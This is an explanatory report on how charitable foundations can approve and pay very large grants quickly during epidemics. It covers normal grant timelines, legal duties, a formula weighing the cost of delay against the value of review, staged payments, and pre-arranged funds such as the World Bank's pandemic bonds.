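# How Foundations Can Make Very Large Grants Quickly in an Emergency

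## How a grant is normally approved, and what an emergency changes

A charitable foundation is an organisation that gives away money for public purposes, usually from an endowment or a living donor's fortune. It gives mainly through grants, which the recipient (the grantee) does not have to repay but must normally spend on an agreed purpose. Large foundations take months to approve a large grant, which is tolerable in ordinary times but may not be during an epidemic. An emergency grant is a commitment that a funder makes much faster than its normal process allows, because delay does harm.

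Most experience with such grants comes from two emergencies. The West African Ebola epidemic began in Guinea in December 2013, and the World Health Organization (WHO) learned of it in March 2014. The WHO declared an international emergency on 8 August 2014 and ended it on 29 March 2016. COVID-19 appeared in China in December 2019. The WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020 and ended it on 5 May 2023.

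### The ordinary route

Suppose a foundation is considering giving a few million dollars over three years to a laboratory at an American university. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* describes the steps such a grant would go through at that large funder, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025, and gives times for most of them.

The first step is sourcing, in which a member of staff, the investigator, talks to the head of the laboratory and writes a short note for senior colleagues, who say whether the idea merits more work. This quick check stops both sides from spending weeks on a proposal that no senior person would back. Applicants seldom start the process themselves. Coefficient Giving's staff find most of their grantees, and the Gates Foundation generally takes no unsolicited proposals, according to its *Our funding*. A good team that nobody on the staff has heard of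 may therefore never be considered.

Investigation comes next and takes most of the time. To catch weak plans, padded budgets and teams that cannot deliver, the investigator asks what the laboratory would do, why it would matter, what might go wrong and how the plan would change with more or less money. A typical investigation at Coefficient Giving lasts one to three months and takes about 20 hours of the applicant's time; complex and multi-year commitments usually take four to six months. According to the Gates Foundation's *How we work*, a programme officer there reviews the proposal with internal and sometimes outside experts, while the team confirms the applicant's tax status and assesses risk.

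The investigator then writes up the case for a manager and senior leadership. They review the argument and make the decision, because an investigator who has spent months with an applicant may want the grant to go ahead for that reason alone. At Coefficient Giving, this often takes only one or two weeks.

After approving a grant, Coefficient Giving usually recommends it to a separate legal body, such as the Good Ventures Foundation, which checks that it may lawfully fund this recipient for this purpose before any money is paid. In 2024 the median time from approval to payment was 22 days for American non-profits and for individuals, 40 days for foreign non-profits, 50 for American universities and 76 for foreign ones. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, warned that especially complicated grants could spend three to six months or more at this stage. Over 99.5% of conditionally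 approved grants have ended in payment, and most of the exceptions came at the grantee's request. The check still has some use, because staff who know it is coming will screen out hopeless cases earlier. But much of the work is settling paperwork and legal form, and a funder could do a good deal of that in advance for organisations it expects to need.

A written agreement records what the money is for, which helps prevent later disagreement. At the Gates Foundation, both parties sign one before funded work starts, and it includes targets, reporting dates and a payment schedule. Reporting then helps the foundation notice projects that have stalled or drifted from their purpose. Requirements vary between foundations. Gates asks for a final report on results and lessons, while Coefficient Giving does not require written reports by default, and its investigators commonly check in every six months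 instead.

In total, the university laboratory waits about six to eight months after someone first notices it. The decision takes a week or two of that, so a funder that sped up only its approval meetings would hardly change when the money arrives.

The Gates Foundation found something similar when it studied its own delays. Its *Our Approach to Shaping, Funding, and Managing Grants* (2010) allowed one to six months for finding an idea and an applicant, three to six for developing the proposal, and one to three for the decision and the agreement. Two years later a team began to map how staff actually worked. According to *Who is Having Success with Learning* (2015), from Grantmakers for Effective Organizations (GEO), an American association of funders, staff were discovering problems late, such as disputed intellectual property or shaky grantee finances, and then redoing work. It was often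 unclear who should advise and who should decide. Small, simple grants got too much scrutiny and some large, complex ones too little.

The team moved the risk questions ahead of the full proposal, set explicit decision points and matched the effort to the risk. The time per grant or contract fell from 75–165 days to 38–118, with a median of 71. (This count evidently starts later in the process than the 2010 timetable.) These are the foundation's own figures, and they don't measure whether the faster grants turned out as well as the slower ones. They suggest that a fair part of an ordinary delay is rework and confusion that protect nobody. The redesign ran from late 2012 to January 2014, which is too long for a funder to carry out a similar reform in the middle of an epidemic.

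Public funders follow much the same order but involve more outsiders and take longer. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) gives applicants at least 90 days to write a proposal, aims to answer within six months and generally issues awards to universities within another 30 days. A programme officer recommends a grant and a division director concurs, but only an appointed grants officer can commit the money. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund medical research, are slower. Peer review takes place four or five months after the due date, and an advisory council considers most applications at about seven months, according to *Timeline for Assignment, Review, and Council* from NIAID, the NIH institute for infectious diseases. Staff then check budgets, conflicts of interest, overlapping grants and research-safety rules before the institute's director decides, as NIH's *Why Does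 It Take Time After Advisory Council* (2026) explains. NIAID's *Timelines & Due Dates* gives 8 to 20 months as the typical wait from due date to award for applications that succeed on the first try.

### Urgent, large and uncertain grants

A grant can feel risky because it is urgent, because it is large, or because nobody knows whether the project will work. These reasons call for different changes to the approval process, but they are easy to confuse.

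When a grant is urgent, funders have reason to remove steps that keep proposals waiting. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) offers Rapid Response Research (RAPID) grants for work that cannot wait for the usual cycle, such as collecting data just after an earthquake. NSF staff review these proposals themselves, without an outside panel. In one 2023 round, NSF asked applicants to email a one-page outline, and a programme officer replied to say whether they could send a full proposal.

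Uncertainty about whether an idea will work is a reason to tolerate failure. NSF has a separate scheme for exploratory research, EAGER, for ideas it has described as "untested, but potentially transformative". Staff also review these proposals internally, even though they need not be urgent, probably because an outside panel has little evidence on which to score an untested idea and a single sceptic can block it. More weeks of review would not show whether the idea works, because that requires trying it. It is more useful for the funder to accept that it may lose the money and to allow enough time to test the idea.

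A grant's size is a reason to have more senior people approve it and to limit how much money is at risk at once. A very large renewal for a well-run vaccination programme may be neither urgent nor uncertain, but a mistake in it would cost far more than a mistake in a pilot study. In 2010 the Gates Foundation gave larger grants more reviews and more senior reviewers. It now reserves the extra levels of review for complex grants and partnership contracts, which seems an improvement, given what the redesign team had found about scrutiny landing in the wrong places. To limit the money at risk, a funder can also pay in tranches, releasing each part of the grant only when a date or condition is met.

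A grant to build a vaccine factory during a pandemic is urgent, large and uncertain, and public schemes are a less useful model for it than they seem. NSF limits the risk of its quick awards (RAPID) and speculative awards (EAGER) largely by keeping them small. NSF's *Implementation of Policy Changes to Proposal and Award Policies and Procedures Guide* (2025) caps RAPID awards at $300,000 over one year and EAGER awards at $400,000 over two years, effective December 2025. At these sizes, an agency can tolerate being wrong quite often. A foundation committing $100 million in a week can't limit its risk this way, so it has to rely on rules agreed beforehand, the terms of payment, or later checks.

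### To whom funders answer

A private foundation answers first to its board, which can overrule or dismiss the staff, and to its donor, who can stop giving. In many foundations the donor sits on the board or chose its members, so the two may not be separate checks. The foundation answers next to regulators, which are the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and state attorneys general in the United States and the Charity Commission in England and Wales. The Charity Commission's *Due diligence monitoring and end use of funds* (2011) also describes trustees as publicly accountable. In practice, grantees and the public can do little more than complain or seek publicity. They can read an American foundation's annual tax return or search the Gates Foundation's published list of grants, but they cannot vote anyone out, and a grantee that hopes for a renewal has a strong reason not to complain.

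A government funder answers to the legislature that approves its budget, to public auditors who examine its spending, and to courts that can rule on whether it followed the law. A researcher whose proposal NSF rejects also receives the reviews, with the reviewers' names removed, and may request reconsideration, while foundations rarely offer rejected applicants anything similar.

Accountability is a loose word, and it needs a fixed meaning before anyone can say whether a fast grant had it. In what follows it has four parts:

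- recorded reasons, written down when the decision was made;
- identifiable decision-makers, named in that record;
- checks by other people, who did not make the decision;
- consequences that follow from what those people find, such as repayment, a penalty or the loss of authority to approve grants.

The definition doesn't require a grant to succeed. A funder can account fully for a grant that failed, and a lucky success doesn't show that the funder accounted for the grant. The definition also allows some of the checking to happen after the money leaves. A review by people who did not approve the grant, done once the money is committed, can supply the third part.

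### What the law still requires

In an emergency, a foundation can skip the second round of expert comment and most of the meetings, which it chose to require, but it must still meet its legal duties.

In the United States, the main rules are tax rules for private foundations, which usually get their money from one or a few donors. One set of rules covers self-dealing, meaning transactions between a foundation and its insiders. These insiders, whom the tax code calls "disqualified persons", include large donors, foundation managers, their close relatives and companies they control. Sales, leases, loans and the supply of goods or services all generally count as self-dealing, according to the IRS. If a large donor's company makes the protective suits that an Ebola clinic needs, the company may donate them, but the foundation generally may not buy them from it, even at a fair price during a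 shortage.

Individuals owe the penalties for self-dealing. According to the IRS's *Taxes on self-dealing*, the insider owes an initial tax of 10% of the amount involved for each year or part of a year, and a manager who knowingly took part owes 5%. If nobody undoes the transaction in time, the insider owes a further 200%, and a manager who refuses to help correct it owes 50%. Each of the two taxes on managers is capped at $20,000 per act, but the insider's taxes have no cap.

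The other main duty, expenditure responsibility, depends on who receives the money. A private foundation generally does not owe it when it funds a public charity, the ordinary kind that draws on broad support. It does when it funds another private foundation, a social welfare organisation that is not a charity, or a body with no tax exemption, such as a company. The IRS's *IRC Section 4945(h)* sets out what the foundation must then do:

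- make a "limited inquiry" into the grantee and its managers before the grant;
- obtain a signed commitment to repay misused money, keep records, report every year and stay out of lobbying and elections;
- collect the grantee's reports on how it spent the money;
- report the grant to the IRS.

The inquiry has to satisfy a reasonable person that the grantee will use the money properly. Its scope depends on the size and purpose of the grant and on the foundation's past experience with the grantee, so it need not take long for a familiar organisation. The reporting requirement is stricter. In a 1977 ruling, the IRS held that a foundation had failed in its duty because it left a grant off its annual return, even though it corrected the omission in a late amended return. If a grantee diverts the money, however, the foundation can still meet the standard if it takes reasonable steps to recover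 the loss and suspends further payments.

A foundation must exercise expenditure responsibility over a grant to a foreign organization unless the organization has IRS recognition as a public charity, or a lawyer, accountant or enrolled tax agent certifies in writing that it is the equivalent of one. If the foundation doesn't meet this requirement, it faces a tax on the grant, as does any manager who knowingly and wilfully agreed to it. The IRS also treats a grant to an agency of a foreign government like a grant to a public charity, which matters in an epidemic. For other foreign grantees, a foundation can generally rely on the written advice for two consecutive tax periods, according to the IRS, so one that obtains it before an outbreak can pay a foreign hospital much sooner than one that starts when the outbreak does.

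In England and Wales, the duties rest on a charity's trustees, the members of its governing board. The Charity Commission's *The essential trustee* summarises these duties as pursuing the charity's purposes, obeying its governing document and the law, acting in its best interests, managing its resources responsibly, using reasonable care and skill, and keeping it accountable. The Commission's *Making grants to charities and other organisations*, new in June 2026, requires appropriate checks on the recipient, and more checks where the risk is higher. Trustees should also set written terms and monitor the spending. They may knowingly accept a higher risk for a project that could achieve a great deal. If the recipient is not a charity, they must restrict the grant to work that serves their own charity's purposes.

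Trustees can still decide quickly. They must inform themselves sufficiently first, but the Charity Commission's *Decision-making for charity trustees* lists urgency, cost, complexity and risk as factors that determine how much information is enough. If a decision goes wrong, the Commission looks at how the trustees made it and what they could reasonably have known at the time. In an emergency, good minutes therefore protect trustees more than a good outcome does. The law generally protects trustees who acted honestly and reasonably, but not those who were negligent or reckless.

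Trustees can usually delegate grant decisions to staff or a sub-committee, within written limits and with clear reporting, but they remain responsible for the results. The Charity Commission advises that they generally should not delegate high-risk or novel decisions, and a very large emergency grant is likely to be both. This advice is good practice rather than strict law, so trustees may depart from it if they can justify doing so. Some governing documents also let the board authorise its chair to make urgent decisions between meetings. The trustees should first agree a written policy on when the chair may use this power, and should review and confirm each decision at their next meeting. If the chair has no such power and the decision is too risky to delegate, the whole board has to decide by telephone.

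## Weighing the cost of delay against the value of checking

An ordinary review prevents some bad grants but makes good projects wait months for money. Whether the review is worthwhile depends mostly on the value lost each day a good project waits, which can be enormous in a pandemic.

### What three months were worth

*Expanding capacity for vaccines against Covid-19 and future pandemics* (Athey, Castillo and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example. A pandemic does $1 trillion of harm a month, counting deaths, illness and economic losses, and would last two years. Vaccinating 70% of the world's people would end it. The vaccine manufacturer needs three months to build its factories and another 21 months to supply that many people.

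A manufacturer can build vaccine factories during the clinical trials instead of waiting for the trials to succeed. Paying for this early construction is called at-risk funding, because the money is lost if the vaccine fails. If the vaccine succeeds, the factories open three months sooner, so every vaccination happens three months sooner and the pandemic ends that much earlier. If the pandemic costs $1 trillion a month, the earlier end is worth $3 trillion. This estimate doesn't depend on who gets the first doses, because everyone's vaccination moves forward by the same three months.

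Doubling the size of the factories also cuts the 21 months to 10.5, which is why the economists say that capacity equals speed. In the example, this saves another $3.5 trillion. The extra capacity does not double the $14 trillion that the original factories would have saved without an early start, because they would still have reached the 70%, but later.

The fuller estimates come from Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues, in *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply*, who modelled richer and poorer countries separately and gave more weight to the first doses, which go to the people at most risk. When Athey and colleagues ran that model on comparable assumptions, building early was again worth $3.0 trillion, and doubling capacity was worth $2.6 trillion. The total benefit of the early factories was $18.8 trillion, against $17.0 trillion in the simple example. (The original paper's headline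 figure is $17.4 trillion, because it assumes that half the capacity opens three months late.)

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Both calculations start from $1 trillion a month and factories of similar size, and Athey and colleagues acknowledge that this limits how far the results can differ. The agreement still supports their practical point that simple arithmetic can be good enough when officials must decide within hours.

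### A rule for one grant

The same arithmetic works for a single grant. Suppose a foundation has a proposal in front of it and can either pay now or review it first. Five numbers matter:

- C, the size of the grant;
- q, the chance that the project is good;
- s, the share of bad projects that the review would catch;
- D, the value lost for each day of delay to a good project;
- t, the length of the review in days.

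Assume for now that the review never rejects a good project, and that a bad project wastes the money but does no other damage.

The review helps only if the project is bad and the reviewers notice. The chance of that is (1 − q) times s, and it saves the whole grant, so the expected saving is (1 − q)sC. The delay hurts only if the project is good, since nobody loses anything when a useless project starts late. Each day therefore costs q times D on average. The review pays for itself as long as the saving is larger than the daily cost multiplied by the number of days, which means as long as

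t < (1 − q)sC / (qD)

Suppose a $10 million grant has a 70% chance of being good, a review would catch half of bad projects, and each day of delay costs $0.5 million if the project is good. The review has a 15% chance of saving $10 million, so its expected value is $1.5 million. Each day of delay has an expected cost of $0.35 million, so the review is worth doing if it takes less than about 4.3 days.

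It moves a good deal when one of the numbers changes:

| Change to the example | Longest review that pays |
|---|---|
| None | 4.3 days |
| The review catches every bad project (s = 1) | 8.6 days |
| The project is very likely to be good (q = 0.9) | 1.1 days |
| The project is as likely to be bad as good (q = 0.5) | 10 days |
| Delay costs half as much (D = $0.25m) | 8.6 days |
| Delay costs 3.5 times as much (D = $1.75m) | 1.2 days |

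No real review can do better than a perfect one, so a funder can test whether a review is worth the delay by assuming it would be perfect. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) states the general principle that one should stop gathering information when even perfect information would be worth less than its cost. With the figures in the example, a funder can rule out any review longer than 8.6 days without knowing how good its reviewers are.

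The formula also shows why slow reviews are reasonable in ordinary times. A 30-day review of the same $10 million grant would be worthwhile if delay cost less than about $71,000 a day, and a 90-day review if it cost less than about $24,000 a day. Delay probably costs less than that for many research grants, though it costs something for nearly all of them. The Hewlett Foundation, a large American funder, argues that it should matter whether a study comes out this year or in two years, and that if it doesn't, the foundation should ask why.

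A funder can pay at once, refuse at once, or review first. *Population-level intervention and information collection in dynamic healthcare policy* describes a model of technology adoption in which the decision-maker adopts anything above an upper threshold, rejects anything below a lower one, and gathers information only in between. A funder with only a few days should likewise use them to review the proposals it is unsure about.

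A larger grant justifies more work within the same few days, but not automatically a longer review. If a project is ten times bigger and also does ten times as much good per day, C and D grow together and the limit stays the same. Charity Entrepreneurship's *different levels of vetting based on grant size* suggests about five times as much vetting for every tenfold increase in money. In practice the increase can be much smaller. The organisation received grants of $150,000 and $1.5 million, and the larger one got only about 1.5 times as much vetting.

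More work need not take more days, because much of the time in an ordinary review is spent waiting. Barnett, Herbert and colleagues (2015), in *Streamlined research funding using short proposals and accelerated peer review*, studied an Australian scheme that was already streamlined. Reviewers spent an average of 36 minutes on each proposal and ten more discussing it, yet applicants waited six to eight weeks for an answer. Those grants were at most AU$80,000, and a $10 million grant needs more than an hour's attention. But a funder that gets its reviewers together on the day a proposal arrives can still shorten t a great deal without changing s. During the SARS outbreak, the Canadian Institutes of Health Research reviewed 18 proposals and approved four within 10 days of submission, according to *Rapid, responsive, relevant (R3) research*.

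### Losing the money and doing harm

The worst outcome considered so far is a wasted $10 million grant. Some projects can also hurt people, as a faulty diagnostic test does when it misses infections. If a bad project would do $20 million of harm on top of the wasted grant, a review that catches it saves $30 million. The expected saving then rises to $4.5 million and the limit to about 12.9 days.

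Funders should weigh the risk of wasting money separately from the risk of harming people, because they can often spend quickly and still wait to expose people. Vaccine factories are the clearest case. The most promising candidate that Athey and colleagues discuss had about a 29% chance of success. Suppose it were the only candidate, and that the factories cost $32 billion, roughly what their example implies at the $10 per course of yearly capacity that they use elsewhere. If the vaccine worked, waiting would cost about $33 billion a day. The formula then gives a maximum worthwhile delay of about 2.4 days, even for a perfect test of the vaccine. The trials in the example take three months, so it made sense to build the factories before the trials finished but hold back the injections until then, because a harmful vaccine would have reached billions of healthy people.

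The American swine flu programme of 1976 shows the danger of combining the two. An outbreak at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, put 13 people in hospital and killed one, and the government set out to vaccinate the whole country. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) recounts that more than 40 million Americans received the vaccine, but the disease never reappeared. There were unforeseen side effects, and public health authorities steadily lost credibility. In the report's introduction, the health secretary Joseph Califano recalls that officials had withheld remaining stocks after linking the vaccine to Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can paralyse and sometimes kill.

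Making the vaccine was easier to defend than giving it to everyone. Manufacturers needed to start early, and if the epidemic had never come, the loss would have been money. One member of the government's vaccine advisory committee wanted to stockpile the vaccine instead of giving it. Stockpiling would have delayed vaccination somewhat if the epidemic had arrived, but far less than starting production then.

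### Paying part of the grant first

A funder can split a single grant in a similar way, paying part of it immediately and the rest after the review. Suppose the foundation pays 20% of the $10 million immediately, which is enough to keep the project going at full speed until the review ends.

If a foundation pays a $10 million grant all at once and the project has a 30% chance of being bad, its expected loss is $3 million. If it instead pays $2 million first and reviews the project before paying the rest, a bad project costs it $2 million when the review catches the problem and $10 million when it doesn't. If those outcomes are equally likely, a bad project costs $6 million on average, and the expected loss is 30% of that, or $1.8 million. Paying in two stages cuts the expected loss by $1.2 million without delaying the work.

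A full review beforehand would save slightly more, $1.5 million, but at $0.35 million a day it loses that advantage within the first day.

This depends on the first payment being enough to start the work. A laboratory that must order a $9 million machine before it can do anything else gains little from $2 million. If the work that the first $2 million pays for could cause the $20 million of harm, early payment prevents none of it. The foundation then does better to review first, provided the review takes less than about 9.4 days.

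Health economists study a similar choice, in which officials can approve a new treatment while research continues or wait for the results before deciding. According to *Calculating the Expected Net Benefit of Sampling for Survival Data*, waiting may suit treatments with large unrecoverable costs, and may be the only option when approval would be hard to reverse.

### Reviews that reject good projects

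The formula so far overstates the review's value because it assumes that the review never rejects a good project. Suppose that a good project is worth $30 million more than it costs, and that the review rejects 5% of good projects. Those rejections cost an average of $1.05 million per project reviewed, which uses up most of the $1.5 million saving and lowers the limit from 4.3 days to about 1.4. If the review rejects more than about 7% of good projects, it does more harm than good even if it takes no time.

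An error rate of 7% would be low for scientific peer review. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026) collects much of the evidence. In an Australian competition, 59% of the 620 winning proposals would sometimes have lost with different reviewers, and only 9% of all 2,705 applications would have won every time. When extra federal money arrived after the 2008 financial crisis, the US national heart and lung institute funded 165 projects that had scored below its usual cut-off. Per dollar, they received about as many citations as 458 projects above the cut-off. This result doesn't prove that the two groups were equally good, and citations are a poor measure of whether a project would help in an epidemic.

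Reviewers also disagree a lot. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) analysed 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders and found only moderate agreement. Using earlier studies of single reviewers, they calculate that a funder would need 6 to 15 reviewers per application to reach the usual standard of good reliability. A score that depends heavily on who gave it can't be a good guide to which projects will fail, although reviewers who agree can also be wrong.

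Most of this evidence concerns close calls between respectable proposals. It provides little information on whether a quick check can find a false bank account, a team with no laboratory or a conflict of interest, which are probably easier to spot. An emergency review should therefore look for glaring faults rather than try to rank proposals finely, because this raises the share of bad projects it catches and lowers the number of good ones it rejects. A second reviewer working at the same time can also help, unless both reviewers miss the same things. If each independently catches half of bad projects, together they catch 75%, and the limit in the original example rises to 6.4 days.

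### When the cost of delay is a guess

The cost of delay is usually the hardest of the five numbers to know. Even for COVID-19, which economists all over the world were studying, Castillo and colleagues list estimates of monthly global losses in their supplementary materials that range from $0.5 trillion, which counts only lost output, to $3.5 trillion, which also includes health and long-run economic damage. They used $1 trillion and called it conservative. The last two rows of the table above apply the same spread to the $10 million grant, which gives a limit of 1.2 to 8.6 days.

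The funder can decide without an exact figure by asking whether the cost of delay is above or below the point at which a particular review stops being worthwhile. For a five-day review in the example, that point is about $430,000 a day. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) mentions a real $10 million grant, for an institute to bring mathematicians into AI safety, that Coefficient Giving approved 12 days after the first conversation. With the example's other numbers, a 12-day review is too long only if delay costs more than about $180,000 a day. Staff may well be able to judge whether delaying a project would cost more than that, even if they couldn't defend a precise estimate.

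The harm from delay may also vary from day to day. A project can lose all its value if it misses a planting season or the peak of an outbreak, while a week's delay beforehand does no harm. *Time-Critical Reasoning* (2013) allows for this by defining the cost of delay as the expected value of the best action now minus the expected value of the best action at a given later time. A delay in payment matters only if the project is waiting for the money. If the team also needs an export licence that will take three weeks, the funder can spend those three weeks checking without holding up the project.

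### When staff time is the limit

The formula assumes that the funder has only one proposal to consider. If one investigator handles proposals in turn, an extra day spent on one also delays all those behind it. With three similar proposals waiting, each extra day delays four proposals instead of one, so the limit in the example falls from 4.3 days to about 1.1. This applies only to days of actual work, because an investigator waiting for a referee's reply can start on the next proposal.

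Some funders believe they are in this position. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving (lukeprog, 2026) estimates that a new staff member would move more than $30 million in the first year. That is about $130,000 per working day, so an extra week spent on one grant holds back about $650,000 in other grants. He says that when the organisation hires one person fewer, the money that person would have granted usually sits in an account for another year.

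The post is a job advertisement, and some readers objected to it. The blogger Scott Alexander, who has evaluated grants for a smaller fund, replied that he could name five organisations that could each put another $10 million to good use. He added that the smaller fund grants millions after temporary evaluators spend a month or two on the task. lukeprog answered that some of these organisations might be in the queue, and that others could use more money well, but not well enough to meet his employer's standard. Another commenter asked, reasonably, why the organisation did not investigate less thoroughly. If large sums do sit idle for a year because nobody has time to investigate, the model implies that funders should check each grant less, at least where a mistake would only waste money.

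### The case for going slowly

The model considers one grant at a time, so it leaves out the value of what a careful study teaches the funder about later grants. *Putting the substance in substantial evidence* (Krebs, Bubela and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to drug approval and gives a hypothetical example in which waiting is better. A new treatment seems to cure 65% of patients and the existing one 55%, but both figures are uncertain. Another trial would take two years, and patients who had to wait would lose about 127 years of good health in total. The trial's results would guide the treatment of 5,000 later patients and save about 435 years of good health.

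Their answer depends on whether patients who miss the new treatment during the two years of research can have it afterwards. The 127 years cover only the health lost during the research, which makes sense if they can. If the 900 who miss it never get another chance, each loses nearly a year of good health on average, or about 790 years in total, and it is better to approve the drug at once. Krebs and colleagues also give a reason for caution. Most of the drugs that American and Canadian regulators approved through their faster, conditional routes later received low ratings for therapeutic value, and these drugs were more likely to have serious safety problems.

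Irreversible harm is a stronger reason to slow down, but it can also be a reason to act quickly. *Investing in climate change adaptation and mitigation* weighs unrecoverable spending, which favours waiting for more information, against irreversible environmental damage, which favours acting early. An epidemic presents the same conflict, because deaths during a review are also irreversible. The balance changes when the grant itself could do permanent damage. The formula values harm at $20 million and treats it like any other loss, as if enough successes elsewhere could make up for it. For some harms that is wrong, and a funder should not let a daily cost of delay override a basic safety check.

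Funders can also repeat one another's errors. If four other foundations each add $10 million to a project because the first foundation approved it, and none of them checks for itself, a total of $50 million depends on the first review. If the extra money doesn't raise the cost of delay, the limit rises from 4.3 days to about 21. The first funder in a crisis should therefore check more carefully than its own grant would justify, or tell the others plainly what it did not check.

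Finally, the people who know most about the cost of delay are often the applicants, who have a reason to exaggerate it. An applicant who doubles the stated cost halves the review time that seems worthwhile. Exaggerating is easy in a large emergency. Ending a pandemic that costs $1 trillion a month one hour sooner would be worth about $1.4 billion, so almost any project can look very valuable if it claims to shorten the pandemic even slightly. A funder's own staff may exaggerate too, if their employer judges them by how much they give away.

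The funder can ask what the project could do with the money this week that it could not do next week, and can check the answer with someone the grant would not pay. It can also offer a first payment that covers the work until the review ends. An applicant with a real deadline will usually accept. One who insists on the full sum may still have a good reason, such as a supplier who wants all the money up front, and the funder can check this by asking to see the supplier's terms.

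## Money set aside in advance and what releases it

A funder that can decide in a day also needs money it can spend that day. In most epidemics the money comes from an appeal. The United Nations (UN) or a government estimates what the response will cost, donors promise part of it, and many pay weeks or months later. A standing fund provides money in the meantime. Before the emergency, donors pay into the fund and agree on its trigger, which is the event, measurement or decision that releases the money.

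### Appeals in 2014 and 2026

The WHO declared an emergency over Ebola in West Africa on 8 August 2014, more than four months after it learned of the outbreak. By then it had counted about 1,800 cases. The large private gifts came after the declaration. The Gates Foundation promised $50 million on 10 September, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook and his wife, Priscilla Chan, gave $25 million on 14 October, and Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, raised his commitment to $100 million on 23 October. Governments gave far more, but the largest sum came even later. President Obama asked Congress for $6.2 billion on 5 November, and Congress approved about $5.4 billion in December.

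In mid-September the UN estimated that the response needed about $1 billion over six months. A month later donors had provided roughly $400 million, and a UN trust fund for unplanned needs held $100,000 of the $20 million promised to it. By then the WHO had counted about 9,000 cases, five times as many as on the day of the declaration. *Now is not the time for the World Bank to step back* (Clarke 2020) cites evidence that a response one month earlier could have prevented more than half the cases in Sierra Leone.

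Appeals were not much quicker in 2026. On 17 May the WHO declared an emergency over an outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda of Bundibugyo virus, a species of Ebola with no approved vaccine. On 5 June the WHO and the African Union's health agency, Africa CDC, announced a six-month plan costing $518 million, according to The Straits Times' *WHO announces $668 million six-month plan to fight Ebola* (2026; headline in Singapore dollars). The Nation Thailand reported that donors had promised $315.8 million at about that time. Two weeks later they had paid less than 10% of what they had promised, according to The Straits Times' *US CDC activates US$107 million in emergency funding for Ebola response* (2026). By late November the outbreak had caused more than 11,600 cases and 5,700 deaths.

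### Insuring against a pandemic

The World Bank set up the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility (PEF) in 2016 so that the response to the next epidemic would not have to wait for a fundraising appeal. The facility had a cash window, which held donors' money that a committee could release at its discretion, and a larger insurance window, which used investors' money.

In July 2017 the World Bank sold $320 million of catastrophe bonds. Investors handed over the money for three years in return for interest, which donors funded by paying premiums. If a pandemic met the conditions in the contract, the World Bank would pass some or all of the money to poor countries. Otherwise the investors would get it back. Insurance companies added $105 million of cover through swaps, which are contracts with a similar effect. The maximum payout depended on the disease. A coronavirus could release all $150 million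 in the riskier of two classes of cover but only a sixth of the $275 million in the other, for a total of $195.84 million.

The insurance window had a parametric trigger, one that fires when published measurements cross fixed thresholds, with no judgement involved. World Bank's *Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility* (2020) lists the conditions for a coronavirus, all of which had to hold at the same time:

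- at least 12 weeks had passed since the outbreak began;
- the running total of cases had reached 250;
- deaths in countries that borrow from the World Bank had reached 250;
- more than one country had at least 20 deaths;
- laboratories had confirmed more than 20% of all reported cases;
- cases in the borrowing countries were growing exponentially.

The risk-modelling firm AIR Worldwide calculated the growth rate from WHO reports. The calculation for each week also required the following week's figures, and the firm published its result three days after that.

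| Date in 2020 | Event | Days since the WHO declared an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March | Cases first met the growth condition | 61 |
| 17 April | AIR Worldwide's finding released the money | 78 |
| 27 April | A committee divided $195.84 million among 64 countries | 88 |
| 30 September | The World Bank had transferred all of it | 244 |

The slow trigger accounts for less than a third of the time before the last payment. Some countries got their money much earlier, though none before mid-May, according to Bretton Woods Project's *World Bank abandons pandemic bond instrument after disastrous Covid-19 response*. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *The World Bank’s Early Support to Addressing COVID-19* explains part of the delay. When a government was to spend the money itself, staff first had to build the grant into a World Bank project. Grants through UN agencies, which took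 more than 60% of the money, went through quickly.

The evaluators also thought the money, which averaged about $3 million per country, might have been more useful if fewer countries had shared it. Existing projects were often a better source of money. In about half the countries, the World Bank let governments redirect money from projects already under way, and some of this was available in March 2020, before the insurance was triggered.

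### Was the insurance worth buying?

Donors paid $107.2 million in premiums and poor countries received $195.84 million, or $1.83 for each dollar of premium. (Clarke puts the premiums at $115 million.) Donors could instead have kept the $107.2 million in an account and spent it on 30 January. That would have been better if a dollar in January did more than 1.83 times as much good as a dollar in late April or later. It may well have, since countries could have bought tests and protective equipment before the worst shortages. But nobody knew in 2017 that a pandemic would arrive within three years, or which disease would cause it.

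The facility's record on Ebola was worse. The cash window paid $11.4 million in 2018 and $50 million in 2019 for two outbreaks in Congo. The insurance window paid nothing, although the second outbreak killed more than 2,200 people. The contract required at least 20 deaths in a second country, and almost all the deaths were in Congo.

Lawrence Summers, a former chief economist of the World Bank, called the facility "an embarrassing mistake" and a case of "financial goofiness" (Igoe, 2019, *World Bank pandemic facility 'an embarrassing mistake,' says former chief economist*). He said this a year before the COVID-19 payout, apparently with Congo in mind. Olga Jonas, another former World Bank economist, said the design "waits for people to die", and one of its conditions does require 250 deaths. Clare Wenham of the London School of Economics concluded in 2019 that the facility served private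 investors more than global health.

Wenham's charge looks weaker after the payout, because the investors and insurers as a group lost about $89 million more than donors had paid in premiums. The charge also does not explain the worst delays. Meenan, in *The future of pandemic financing*, doubts that investors asked for the growth condition, because it made their risk harder to judge. He suggests that it may have been there to lower the premiums donors paid, since every extra condition makes a payout less likely.

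Staff at the Centre for Disaster Protection, which advises on how to finance disaster relief, made the best case for trying again. Meenan and Clarke both worked there. Clarke accepts that the insurance paid too late. He argues that any such scheme has to choose between paying early, with some false alarms, and waiting until a pandemic is certain, as the facility did. He would have the facility pay smaller sums sooner and more often, which would cost more.

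Clarke's stronger argument is that governments can break a promise to pay just when countries need the money, as the United States did when it suspended its contributions to the WHO in 2020, while a bond's investors have already handed over theirs. He adds that the World Bank's Crisis Response Window, another emergency scheme, had taken an average of 398 days from the start of a crisis to the first payment. The unpaid pledges of June 2026 support his point about promises. But they support any fund that donors have filled in advance, and a plain bank account gives the same protection as a bond. Insurance is the better choice mainly when donors can afford a yearly premium but not the whole sum in advance.

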